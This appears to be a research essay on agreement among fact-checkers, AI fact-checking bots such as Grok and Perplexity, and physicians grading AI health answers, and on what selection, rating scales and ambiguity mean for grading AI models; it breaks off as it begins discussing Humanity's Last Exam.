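*Fact-check?* gives a small example of how filtering out unclear cases can raise agreement. It studied Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, which users tag under a post to ask whether the post is true. Two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded whether each one called the post true, called it false, gave a mixed answer or declined. They agreed on 84. Both recorded 72 of the replies as calling the post either true or false, and they agreed on 71 of those, but they agreed on only 13 of the other 28.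 Leaving out those 28 raised agreement from 84% to 99%, even though the two people were classifying Grok's replies, which is easier than judging the posts themselves.

A similar filter may explain some of the high agreement on social media. Community Notes lets X users attach corrections to posts. According to *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, only 0.9% of the fact-checked tweets had both a Community Note and a reply linking to a professional fact-check. The two sources agreed closely on those few tweets, but that is little evidence of whether they would agree on the other 99%.

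When fact-checkers choose their own claims, they also leave out many plain truths. In Altuncu and colleagues' collection, the median organization with at least 500 checks rated 1.1% of its claims true. Wisconsin Watch, a newsroom that answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% true. Grok's questions also come from its users, and of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict in early 2026, it called 51.4% true.

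People who supervise an AI model are in the same position as Wisconsin Watch. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has to work with whatever the user asked, and can't drop the question because the evidence is thin. Experiments that give fact-checkers a fixed set of items are closer to this situation than comparisons of published checks are.

### Three fact-checkers and 207 articles

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers through a freelancing site and gave each of them the same 207 news articles. Facebook supplied 796 articles, which its software had picked because they dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or misleading, or had spread widely. The researchers removed 34 dead links and 299 articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 at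 random from the rest. The fact-checkers worked alone, researching what they took to be each article's central claim and choosing True, Misleading, False or Not sure.

All three fact-checkers chose the same verdict for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and each gave a different verdict on the remaining 8.7%. On average, any two fact-checkers agreed 63% of the time, since a two-to-one split contains one matching pair out of three. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.38, because chance would have produced about 41% agreement.

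The three freelance fact-checkers also rated each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single score. The scores of any two fact-checkers correlated at 0.62 on average. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the others (0.69). Four journalists who had just finished a mid-career fellowship later rated the same articles, and their scores correlated at 0.67, so the result doesn't depend on the three freelancers.

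Even this set involved some selection. Facebook did not explain in detail how its software picked the articles. The researchers then discarded more than a third of the pool because those articles lacked a factual claim up front, though an AI model's users would ask about some of them too.

### How lay crowds compared

The study also recruited 1,128 Americans online to rate the articles. Participants saw only the headline and opening sentence, did no research and spent an average of 36 seconds on each article. One person's rating is unreliable, but averaging the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans cancels out many individual errors. When participants could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which is not significantly below the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. Without the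 name, it took twelve people to get a similar result. With the name and 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

This benchmark favours the crowd because it correlates the crowd's scores with the average of three fact-checkers, but correlates each fact-checker's scores with those of only one other. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agree with each other would have scores that correlate at about 0.72 with their average. By that standard, 22 laypeople come close to one professional but don't beat one, which is still impressive given that they had read only two sentences.

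The crowd did worst on articles that divided the fact-checkers. When 26 people who saw the publishers' names rated one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that most had not, their combined score was higher for the true one 86% of the time. Whether or not the crowd saw the publisher's name, the figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and below 80% for the rest. Some of that drop may occur because a two-to-one vote is a less certain label than a unanimous one.

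### Items from AI systems and their users

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) used posts that people had asked an AI system to check. They collected 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, two AI assistants with accounts on X, from February to September 2025. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 100 posts. In the version released in February 2026, the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. They agreed with the Grok bot 54.5% of the time and with the Perplexity bot 57.7% of the time, both significantly lower. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better, and their agreement with the professionals was not significantly below 64.0%.

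A version from September 2026, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, has two more authors and a larger sample. In *Fact-check?*, three hired professionals rated 188 posts that both bots had answered as false, uncertain or true. The professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with them 57.9% of the time. If the professionals used the three categories equally often, they would agree 33% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.39. Less even use would make kappa lower. Either way, their agreement would not be meaningfully better than Allen and colleagues' result.

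The drop from 64.0% to 59.3% could easily be sampling error. If the posts varied as much as Allen and colleagues' articles did, an estimate from 100 of them could be off by about seven points in either direction. The gap between Grok and the professionals shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but about half of the narrowing came from the professionals agreeing less with each other. The two Grok figures also may not describe the same system. A model can evidently match the human rate while disagreeing with a professional on two posts in five, which complicates grading it.

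*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the work of supervising an AI model, because its experts checked what AI systems had said about politics and the news. A language model broke each answer into single, specific claims, and specialists with fact-checking experience marked each claim true or false. Under their written guidelines, a claim was false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, so ambiguous and legitimately disputed claims counted as true. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.47 on the claims used while developing the guidelines and 0.39 on about 300 new ones. About a fifth of the new claims were unsupported, so if the experts marked "false" at that rate, their raw agreement was roughly 80%.

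The experts also recorded their reasons. Most disagreements came from how strictly they applied the standard, not from different beliefs about the facts. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. Two experts could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amounted to "most". Experts in the same project agreed considerably more (0.72) about whether an answer was politically neutral, which they judged using a flowchart.

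### AI fact-checkers compared with each other

AI systems don't give more consistent verdicts. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They differed less sharply on the remaining third.

*Fact-check?* reports much higher agreement for what looks like the same comparison. One of Perplexity's models confirmed 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. But those percentages exclude posts that Perplexity could not resolve and posts that Grok gave a mixed verdict. In a sample of 200 posts with mixed verdicts, Perplexity rated 100 accurate and 67 inaccurate. When all these cases are included and the results are weighted by how often Grok gives each verdict, the two systems agree on about 60% of posts and contradict each other on about 13%. Most of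 the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from excluding the unclear cases.

Newer models may contradict each other less. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the fact-checking platform Lenz with university co-authors, gave 997 claims submitted by users to five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5. Each model chose one of five verdicts from True to False. All five agreed on 37% of the claims. Pairs of models agreed on 63% on average, with a range of 49% to 76%. Only 3% of claims got a True from one model and a False from another, though extreme verdicts are easier to avoid on a five-point scale than on a three-point one. Lenz had also rewritten the claims in neutral wording to make them easier to verify, which probably increased agreement.

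The models disagreed mostly about the middle of the scale, as PolitiFact and the *Post* did. When a majority of the five models chose True, the vote was unanimous 54% of the time, compared with only 5% for Mostly True. The models gave 76% of their answers a confidence rating of 9 or 10 out of 10. One model's confidence was therefore a poor predictor of whether the others would agree, although agreement was much more common when all five were confident.

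### Is selection the reason?

Human fact-checkers agree slightly less on items they were assigned than on claims their organizations chose.

| Study | Who chose the items | Agreement between two raters | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | Both organizations | 64% | 0.47 |
| Lelo | The organizations | 68% | Not available |
| Lee and colleagues | Both organizations | 69.6% | Not available |
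| Allen and colleagues | Facebook's software and the researchers | 63% | 0.38 |
| Renault and colleagues, February | Users of X and the researchers | 64.0% | Not available |
| The same study, September | Users of X and the researchers | 59.3% | About 0.39 or lower |
| Wilde and colleagues, new claims | Software that extracted claims from AI answers | Roughly 80%, with only two verdicts | 0.39 |

The gap is even smaller for correlations. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between the published ratings of PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 for their own two panels. If selection removes many of the hardest claims, we might expect a larger difference. But newsroom fact-checking differs from these experiments in several other ways, some of which raise agreement while others lower it.

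Differences in rating scales probably hide part of the selection effect. Everyone on a panel used the same verdicts, while PolitiFact and the *Post* used different scales with no agreed way to convert between them. This makes it harder for published checks to agree, yet they agreed at least as much as the panels did. Their other advantages, which may include selection, therefore probably raise agreement by more than the table suggests.

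Rating whole articles explains little of the disagreement. In Allen and colleagues' study, each fact-checker decided what an article's central claim was, so they may sometimes have rated different claims. Wilde and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning single claims, and agreement corrected for chance was hardly different.

Limited time is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a trial of 20 articles, Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes on each, whereas a published check can take many hours or days. Some errors look like the result of a quick search. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One of these claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.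 But Allen and colleagues also had their fact-checkers discuss the larger disagreements from the trial, and found "real, reasoned disagreements" and no sign of sloppiness.

Published fact-checks might agree more than individual fact-checkers do when several editors decide each rating, even if reporters never drop hard claims. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the average score from Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers correlated at 0.81 with the average from the four journalists, well above the correlation between individuals on either panel. Nobody on the panels had chosen the articles, so combining several people's judgments was enough to raise agreement. PolitiFact's three editors discuss a claim and then vote instead of averaging independent scores, but their vote should also reduce the effect of some individual quirks.

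None of the studies above compared how often fact-checkers agree on claims they would choose with how often they agree on claims they would normally pass over. To make this comparison, researchers could take the factual statements from a new political debate, ask two newsrooms which ones they would choose, and then have both check a random sample of all the statements. Both would use the same scale, with a "can't tell" option, and keep their usual editors and deadlines. They would also have to finish before anyone published a verdict, since otherwise they could look up each other's answers, and the statements both would have chosen are the most likely to have a published check. If selection matters, the newsrooms should agree more on the statements both would have chosen than on those neither would. If they agree equally on both groups, editing and time become the better explanations, and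 the researchers could separate those by giving some statements to individuals working alone and varying the hours allowed.

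## Why do they choose different claims and reach different verdicts?

Fact-checking organizations choose different claims because their missions differ, their staffs are small and their contracts pay for some kinds of check but not others. When two of them check the same claim and disagree, it is most often because they use different rating scales or understand the claim differently. Disputes over the evidence seem rarer, though they can overturn a confident verdict.

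### How organizations pick claims

Most fact-checkers consider a claim only if public evidence could settle it and it has already spread. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, calls these conditions checkability and virality. Opinions and factual claims on which no public data exist aren't checkable. Virality matters because correcting an obscure rumour can give it a larger audience. Among the remaining claims, editors favour those that involve prominent people, concern a subject in the news or could do harm if people believed them. Prominence, topicality and potential harm are matters of degree, so two editors with identical criteria can still choose different claims from the same day's news.

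Cazzamatta looked for signs of these criteria in 860 checks that the news agencies Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP), Germany's dpa and Spain's EFE published in 2022. Nearly all of Reuters's articles (96.6%) indicated that the claim had gone viral, compared with 23.5% of dpa's. But about 73% of dpa's checks and only 32% of Reuters's dealt with socially relevant subjects, such as elections, policy, war, dangerous health advice and scams. Reuters's other checks included invented gaffes by world leaders and rumours about Queen Elizabeth's funeral. These figures count only the reasons visible in the articles, so dpa may well choose viral claims without mentioning that they are viral.

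Some claims come from readers. AFP's Brazilian service mentioned a reader's request in 15.8% of its checks and EFE in 9.3%, while Reuters and dpa never did. Requests are especially useful where people share rumours in private WhatsApp groups, which fact-checkers cannot monitor. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals for *Show Me the Work*, some of whom ran tiplines for this reason. One interviewee, a Nigerian editor, said his staff meet weekly to discuss which of the reporters' suggestions are trending and checkable before he assigns them.

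An organization's mission can nearly rule out whole subjects. In 2022, domestic politics made up 1.3% of checks at Reuters, which writes for clients around the world, and 16.4% at dpa, which is owned by German media companies. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, a survey of 141 organizations in 71 countries, found that 19% concentrated on political claims, 24% on nonpolitical online falsehoods, and 57% did roughly equal amounts of both. A newsroom that follows parliamentary speeches will rarely check the same claims as one that follows doctored videos.

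Few organizations have enough people to cover their whole mission. In the same survey, 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees and about three quarters had annual budgets under $500,000. The share that checked any claims about climate science fell from 75% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 60% to 40%. It is unclear from the survey whether teams had narrowed their scope deliberately or had run short of staff. Competition for exclusives probably explains little of the low overlap between organizations, since Cazzamatta notes that fact-checkers, unlike most reporters, are glad to see others correct the same falsehood.

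### Platform contracts

Meta pays outside organizations to check posts on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. It gives fact-checkers a pool of possible falsehoods, they choose which to examine, and Meta usually shows a post to fewer people once they find it inaccurate. Meta ended the program in the United States in 2025 but kept it elsewhere. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, 56% of the organizations surveyed took part that year, and more than a third of the participants who gave details got over half their revenue from the program.

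Meta's program does not allow fact-checkers to rate politicians' own claims. The exclusion covers candidates, office holders, many of their senior appointees, and parties and their leaders, according to *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau, 2026). Meta justifies the rule on grounds of free expression and respect for the democratic process. Many of the 20 fact-checkers Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed in the European Union disagreed with it. One complained that it exposes users with small audiences to checks while politicians can spread disinformation without sanction from the platform.

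Participants can still check politicians on their own websites. More than 70% of respondents to the survey by Gonzalez and colleagues said their organization did so often or very often, although the survey included only 23 fact-checkers in the EU. Cazzamatta's count of published articles suggests a stronger effect on news agencies, because 88% to 100% of their checks dealt with online rumours instead of statements by public figures. News agencies may be unusual, since most of them took up this kind of fact-checking only after the Meta program began.

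The contract also affects how fact-checkers record a claim. Some of Cazzamatta's interviewees got around the ban by checking posts from ordinary users who had repeated a politician's falsehood, since those posts count toward the contract. The same claim might therefore appear under a senator's name in one archive and as an anonymous Facebook post in another. Researchers who match claims by speaker, as both Lim and Markowitz et al. did, would not recognize these as the same claim.

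### The tilt toward falsehoods

Most of these filters favour claims that look false. As reported earlier, about 8% of the verdicts from 39 organizations were "true", compared with 51.4% of Grok's clear verdicts on posts that users asked about. *Fact-check?* based the Grok figure on 19,042 posts from January and February 2026. People who tag Grok under a post usually doubt the post, so the comparison suggests that about half of what they doubt is accurate and that professional fact-checkers seldom publish checks confirming such claims.

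Choice of subject can't explain much of the gap. The share of posts that Grok judged true ranged only from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and climate, so someone who picked posts by topic alone would still find about half of them accurate by Grok's standard. Volunteers who write Community Notes also choose which posts to annotate, and the share they judged accurate falls between Grok's and the professionals'. They vouched for the post in 27.3% of their notes on the same pool of posts, even though X never displays such notes.

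True verdicts fell from 13% of professional fact-checks in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Newer organizations account for only part of the decline, because the share also fell to 7% among those already active by 2018. Meta's program grew during this period, but *Fact-check?* doesn't establish which selection criteria caused the decline.

Grok often disagrees with professionals, so its verdicts are a weak substitute for ground truth. The researchers also estimated the share of accurate posts using Perplexity's judgments on a sample of 600 requests as the reference, and got 50.2%. The true share could be near 8% only if both systems' errors leaned heavily in the same direction.

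Snopes rated about 29% of its claims True or Mostly True between May 2019 and August 2022, compared with 11% at PolitiFact. As with the two Portuguese outlets, the gap could come from which claims they chose rather than how strictly they rated them, so comparing their standards requires claims that both have checked.

### How Snopes and PolitiFact differ

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of why two organizations reach different verdicts. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to match claims whose one-sentence summaries were similar enough, giving more weight to unusual words. They chose this method and the similarity threshold by testing several options on the statements that Lim had matched by hand.

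The software found a match at PolitiFact for 749 of Snopes's claims. After the researchers merged PolitiFact's two lowest ratings, 521 of the 749 pairs (69.6%) had identical ratings and 228 did not. Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, removed only 35 of the 228 differences.

The first author and a student then independently decided whether each of the 228 pairs concerned the same claim, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. The student proposed reasons for the remaining differences, the first author grouped them into four themes, and all the authors reviewed the results until they agreed.

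| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Share of the 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has categories that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | 43% |
| The organizations focused on different things | 59 | 26% |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | 25% |
| One published earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 1 | Under 1% |

Snopes can label a claim Miscaptioned or Scam where PolitiFact has to use a rating such as False, even though both may have found the same thing.

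The 57 mismatched pairs are software errors. In one, Snopes rated True the claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while PolitiFact rated False the claim that only one person died that day. The two findings are compatible even though the ratings are opposite.

Fact-checkers can reach different verdicts on similar claims because they focus on different facts. Snopes examined the statement that members of Congress had voted in 2022 to give themselves a 21% pay raise and rated it False, because their salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact agreed about the salaries but rated a nearly identical statement Mostly False, giving it some credit because a 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets that lawmakers use to run their offices.

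The one pair that Lee and colleagues counted as a contradiction concerned the Republican politician Ben Carson. Social media posts claimed Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written in a 2014 column that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported immediately and stripped of citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact objected that the word could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

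### Does only one real conflict remain?

Lee and colleagues concluded that the two organizations agree closely, with a single conflict among 749 matching claims. That conclusion depends on setting aside the other 227 differences, and some of the reasons for doing so are better than others.

Removing the differences caused by Snopes's extra categories is reasonable if the two articles reached the same finding. Removing the 57 mismatched pairs is also reasonable, but the researchers looked for mismatches only among pairs with different ratings. They did not check whether the 521 pairs with identical ratings concerned the same claim. Two unrelated rumours can easily both be rated False, so some of the apparent agreement may come from faulty matches.

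In the researchers' own test on Lim's data, about 75% of the pairs that the software matched were genuine. The 57 errors among the 228 differing pairs fit that estimate, at exactly 25%. If a quarter of the 521 agreeing pairs were also mismatched, about 391 genuine agreements would remain alongside 171 genuine differences, and the rate of identical ratings would still be 69.6% (391 of 562). Removing mismatches only from the differing pairs raises the rate to 75% (521 of 692). The test used politicians' statements, so its error rate may not apply exactly to Snopes's rumours.

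The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. Snopes and PolitiFact knew the same facts about congressional pay but disagreed about what the claim meant, because they differed on whether money for running an office has anything to do with a "pay raise". Readers of both articles can see that the organizations accept the same facts, but a judge who has to give the claim one label must first decide what the claim means.

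The Carson case has the same cause. Nobody disputed what Carson wrote, and the wording supports both interpretations because deportation suggests that Carson had immigrants in mind, but only a citizen can have citizenship revoked. The case differs from the other 59 mainly in that the two readings led to verdicts on opposite sides of the scale. Including it, there are 60 disagreements about meaning.

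Those 60 are about 9% of the pairs left after removing the known mismatches, or 11% if a quarter of the agreeing pairs were also mismatched. Disagreement about meaning therefore affects roughly one shared claim in ten, compared with the one in 749 the study emphasizes.

Some of these disagreements would not matter to a developer who only needs to separate true claims from false ones. On congressional pay, for instance, both verdicts are on the false side. But merging neighbouring ratings resolved only 35 differences in total, so at least 24 of the 59 differences of focus remained. In those cases the verdicts were further apart than False and Mostly False.

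### When the evidence changes

In the 13 cases that Lee and colleagues attribute to timing, Snopes rated the claim Unproven and PolitiFact rated it False. One was a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Snopes published its check on April 9, 2021, and PolitiFact followed three days later, citing Snopes's article. New evidence may have appeared in those three days, or PolitiFact may have been more willing to call a claim false when nobody had produced evidence for it. The two ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

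A verdict can also weaken over time. On September 15, 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus behind COVID-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day PolitiFact rated the statement Pants on Fire. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) wrote that the virus's genetic structure ruled out laboratory manipulation. Facebook labeled the clip of the interview as false information.

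PolitiFact removed the check from its database on May 17, 2021, pending a review. It explained in an editor's note that the check's sources had included researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated, and that this assertion had become "more widely disputed". PolitiFact described the claim it had checked as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", but did not rate it true. It kept the original article online as an archive.

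The verdict was more confident than some of the sources the article cites. A group of biologists stated flatly that the virus was not a laboratory construct, but Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, said the evidence was "very strongly leaning" that way, and a World Health Organization spokeswoman called an animal origin "probable, likely". The rating system could not record these differences in confidence, and Funke gave the claim the lowest rating on the scale.

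The article also separated Yan's claim from a weaker one. It acknowledged that researchers might have been studying a natural virus that then escaped from a laboratory. Someone who remembered only that a lab origin was rated "Pants on Fire" would miss that distinction, and a dataset that stored only a short summary with the rating would omit it.

An answer key built from PolitiFact's database in early 2021 would have penalized a model for calling the question open. A key built that June would not have included the check. If several organizations had relied on the same experts in 2020, comparing their verdicts would have shown strong agreement and no sign that PolitiFact would withdraw its rating.

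### Does every checked claim have a correct rating?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, questioned the assumption behind all of this, that a claim has a correct rating that fact-checkers might miss. They criticized fact-checkers for rating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one, and for calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. In their view, both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and not open to genuine political debate. If they are right, many checked claims have no determinate truth value, and two organizations can disagree without either making a mistake.

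*The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking* (Fernández-Roldán and Teira, 2024) gives an example of a compound statement. A Spanish politician said that Marine Le Pen's party and the left-wing party Podemos had voted in the European Parliament against "the liberal proposal" to recognize Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela. The fact-checking organization Newtral rated this Misleading. It found that three other parties had joined the liberals in registering the proposal and that some other parties had also voted against it, but it did not explain how it combined these two findings into one rating.

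A verdict can also depend on an unstated choice of measure. Newtral rated as True the claim that Andalusia has the same number of graduates as countries like Germany, which makes sense only as a percentage, since Germany has about ten times as many people. It also rated as True the claim that Andalusia had created more jobs than any other Spanish region, but there it used absolute numbers, which favour Andalusia because it is Spain's most populous region. A fact-checker who used percentages for both claims, or totals for both, might have reached a different verdict on one of them.

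The argument is strongest for statements like these, which have no single truth value until someone decides how to divide or interpret them. It's weaker for claims about causes, which Uscinski added to the list in 2015, because some of them, like the one about medical bankruptcies, have a correct answer once someone defines the terms. Predictions differ from both because events may eventually settle them, even though nobody can verify them today.

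Amazeen replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalized too far from their examples and had offered no figures to support some of their criticisms. She presented her own evidence of consistent verdicts and argued that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians engage in clear deception. Her campaign data count against the broadest version of Uscinski and Butler's argument. If political claims were generally neither definitely true nor definitely false, fact-checkers should have had trouble agreeing on which advertisements contained something inaccurate, but they agreed more often than chance would predict.

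We can learn much less from her evidence about graded ratings, which she had merged. Both sides can therefore be right about different claims. Many statements are wrong under any sensible reading, while others have a definite rating only after an editor decides what they mean.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, later extended the criticism to researchers who use fact-checks to decide what counts as misinformation. They repeat Uscinski's earlier objection that agreement between fact-checkers may reflect shared bias. On this view, high agreement could never vindicate fact-checkers even though low agreement would count against them, so other evidence is needed to settle whether they are biased.

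### Partisan bias

Partisan bias could influence which politicians fact-checkers examine and how severely they rate them. The main evidence, which Fernández-Roldán and Teira describe as preliminary, is that some leading US fact-checking organizations find falsehoods more often among right-wing politicians than among left-wing ones. This could be because fact-checkers judge the right more harshly or pick its weaker statements, or because right-wing politicians say more false things.

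Published checks cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the claims checked are not a random sample of what each side says. Organizations also don't publish a complete record of the claims they investigated and dropped, so an outsider cannot tell whether a newsroom discards accurate statements from one party more readily than from the other.

There is some evidence against bias in which claims fact-checkers select. Between 2018 and 2021, they did not check Republican members of Congress more often than Democratic ones. A member's prominence predicted how often they were checked, but their party did not. This doesn't rule out bias, because an organization could check both parties equally often and still choose more dubious statements from one of them.

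Under the International Fact-Checking Network's code, members should not concentrate on any one side, but each organization decides what balance means. One organization might check equal numbers of statements from each party, while another checks whichever claims are spreading fastest. If one party's false claims are spreading faster, the two policies will produce different archives even when nobody favours either party.

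Bias can explain disagreement between fact-checkers only if their biases differ, in which case one organization should be consistently more lenient toward one party when both check the same claims. Lee and colleagues did not look for this pattern among the 228 differences in their data. Their two main examples fit it poorly, though two are far too few to rule it out. The pay claim concerned Congress as a whole, and on the Carson claim the stricter organization was PolitiFact, which rejected an accusation against a Republican.

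Allen and colleagues found that individual fact-checkers' scores correlated less for political articles than for others. Political bias might be responsible, but political claims may also be vaguer or harder to research. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving fact-checkers identical statements about, say, unemployment and randomly attributing them to a Democrat or a Republican. Any difference in the average ratings would come from the speaker's party.

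### Four kinds of cause

The reasons for different verdicts fall into four groups, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Miscaptioned at Snopes, False at PolitiFact | A shared scale, or a written finding without a rating |
| Meaning of the claim | The congressional pay raise | Wording with only one reading, or a separate verdict for each reading |
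| State of the evidence | The laboratory origin of COVID-19 | More evidence, and a dated verdict open to revision |
| Standards or values | Whether an omission is "important" or "critical" | Agreed thresholds for standards; a choice about whose judgment counts for values |

Of the 171 genuine differences between Snopes and PolitiFact, 98 came from the rating scale, 60 from the meaning of the claim and 13 from the state of the evidence, if Lee and colleagues attributed the 13 correctly. They had no category for standards, so they would have counted any disagreements over standards under another cause. The pay raise might be one of these, if PolitiFact agreed that the claim was about salaries but gave more credit for a related fact. Partisan bias has no row of its own because it can work through several causes. For example, a fact-checker might read an opponent's words less charitably or demand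 more evidence from one side.

Differences in rating scales are the easiest to remove, because a written finding can replace a label. Full Fact, a British organization, publishes verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify which part of a claim is wrong. In Cazzamatta's sample, 30% of dpa's checks explained what was wrong without any label, which she connects to dpa's greater interest in politics. A written finding also keeps information that a developer would lose by converting one organization's labels into another's.

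Rewording works for ambiguous claims if somebody can establish which reading matters. Researchers could ask readers in a survey what they took "pay raise" to mean, and if nearly all of them thought of salaries, Snopes's verdict would better answer the question they had in mind. Carson could say who he meant to include in "anyone", although a politician under attack has a reason to choose the convenient reading. Fact-checkers can rate each part of a compound statement separately, but they would still need a rule for combining the ratings whenever someone demands a single label.

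More evidence resolves a dispute only when it exists and people can get it. Until then, an "unproven" rating is more accurate than a guess. Dating each verdict also lets readers and dataset builders see which evidence the fact-checker could have known about.

Standards are harder to align because fact-checkers don't always know what theirs are. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed struggled to explain how they reach a final verdict, and one referred to "instinct". Discussion helps somewhat. At one Polish organization, the whole team has to agree before an article is published. This limits the influence of any one person's standard, but it may also keep the most disputed claims out of the archive.

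Strict written rules would make verdicts more consistent, as Fernández-Roldán and Teira argue, but politicians could learn to get around them by adding a word such as "reportedly". A rule can also produce consistently wrong verdicts. Guidelines still leave room for judgment. For example, the specialists in *NewsBench* shared written guidelines but disagreed, mostly about how strictly to apply them.

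Better rules and more evidence cannot fully settle disagreements about a threshold that depends on values. Two editors who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether omitting a figure would seriously mislead the public. They can publish both judgments, or someone can decide whose judgment determines the rating.

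## Do experts in science and medicine disagree as much?

Physicians and scientists also disagree often about hard cases, so the pattern isn't unique to journalism. The studies can't show which profession disagrees most because they measure different things. One counts pairs of physicians who grade the same answer differently, another counts recorded answers that an auditor disputes, and a third compares 73 teams' estimates of the same effect. The causes of disagreement are easier to compare than the rates.

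### Physicians grading AI answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well AI models answer health questions. To check its automated grading, physicians decided whether a model's answer met a written criterion, for example about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

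They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.37.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The rate varied a little across 26 medical specialties, but no two differed by more than chance could explain.

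Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. For example, if a user asks whether a dose is safe without giving an age or medical history, one physician may accept an answer that assumes a healthy adult, while another may think the model should have asked first.

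In HealthBench, the disagreement rate among physicians was 13.4% for prompts about questions that medicine has not settled, almost the same as for prompts with no uncertainty. This surprising similarity may reflect what the physicians were grading. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer described the evidence as unclear. HealthBench therefore provides little evidence of how often doctors disagree over treatment.

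Even missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in the grades to individual cases and interpret it as noise in physicians' judgment. That overstates the noise, because their model has no term for how good each answer was. If both physicians pass one answer and both fail another, the difference counts toward the 81.8% even though the physicians agreed on both answers. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which implies that differences between physicians grading the same case still make up roughly 60% of the variation.

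Some of that disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No one graded the same HealthBench case twice, but pathologists have diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. On slides showing atypia, a category between harmless and cancerous, their second diagnosis matched their own first only 53% of the time.

The choice of measure changes how reliable physicians appear. HealthBench scores its automated grader by macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing when a rubric criterion is "met" and when it is "not met". By that measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the GPT-4.1 test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

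OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, in April 2026. The Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that the benchmark uses conversations written by physicians, several levels of physician scoring and filtered data. If the filtering removes contested cases, physicians will agree more on the cases that remain. Agreement among published fact-checks may be higher for the same reason.

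### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Experts should disagree less about exam questions, which are meant to have one right answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. The paper calls each solution "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

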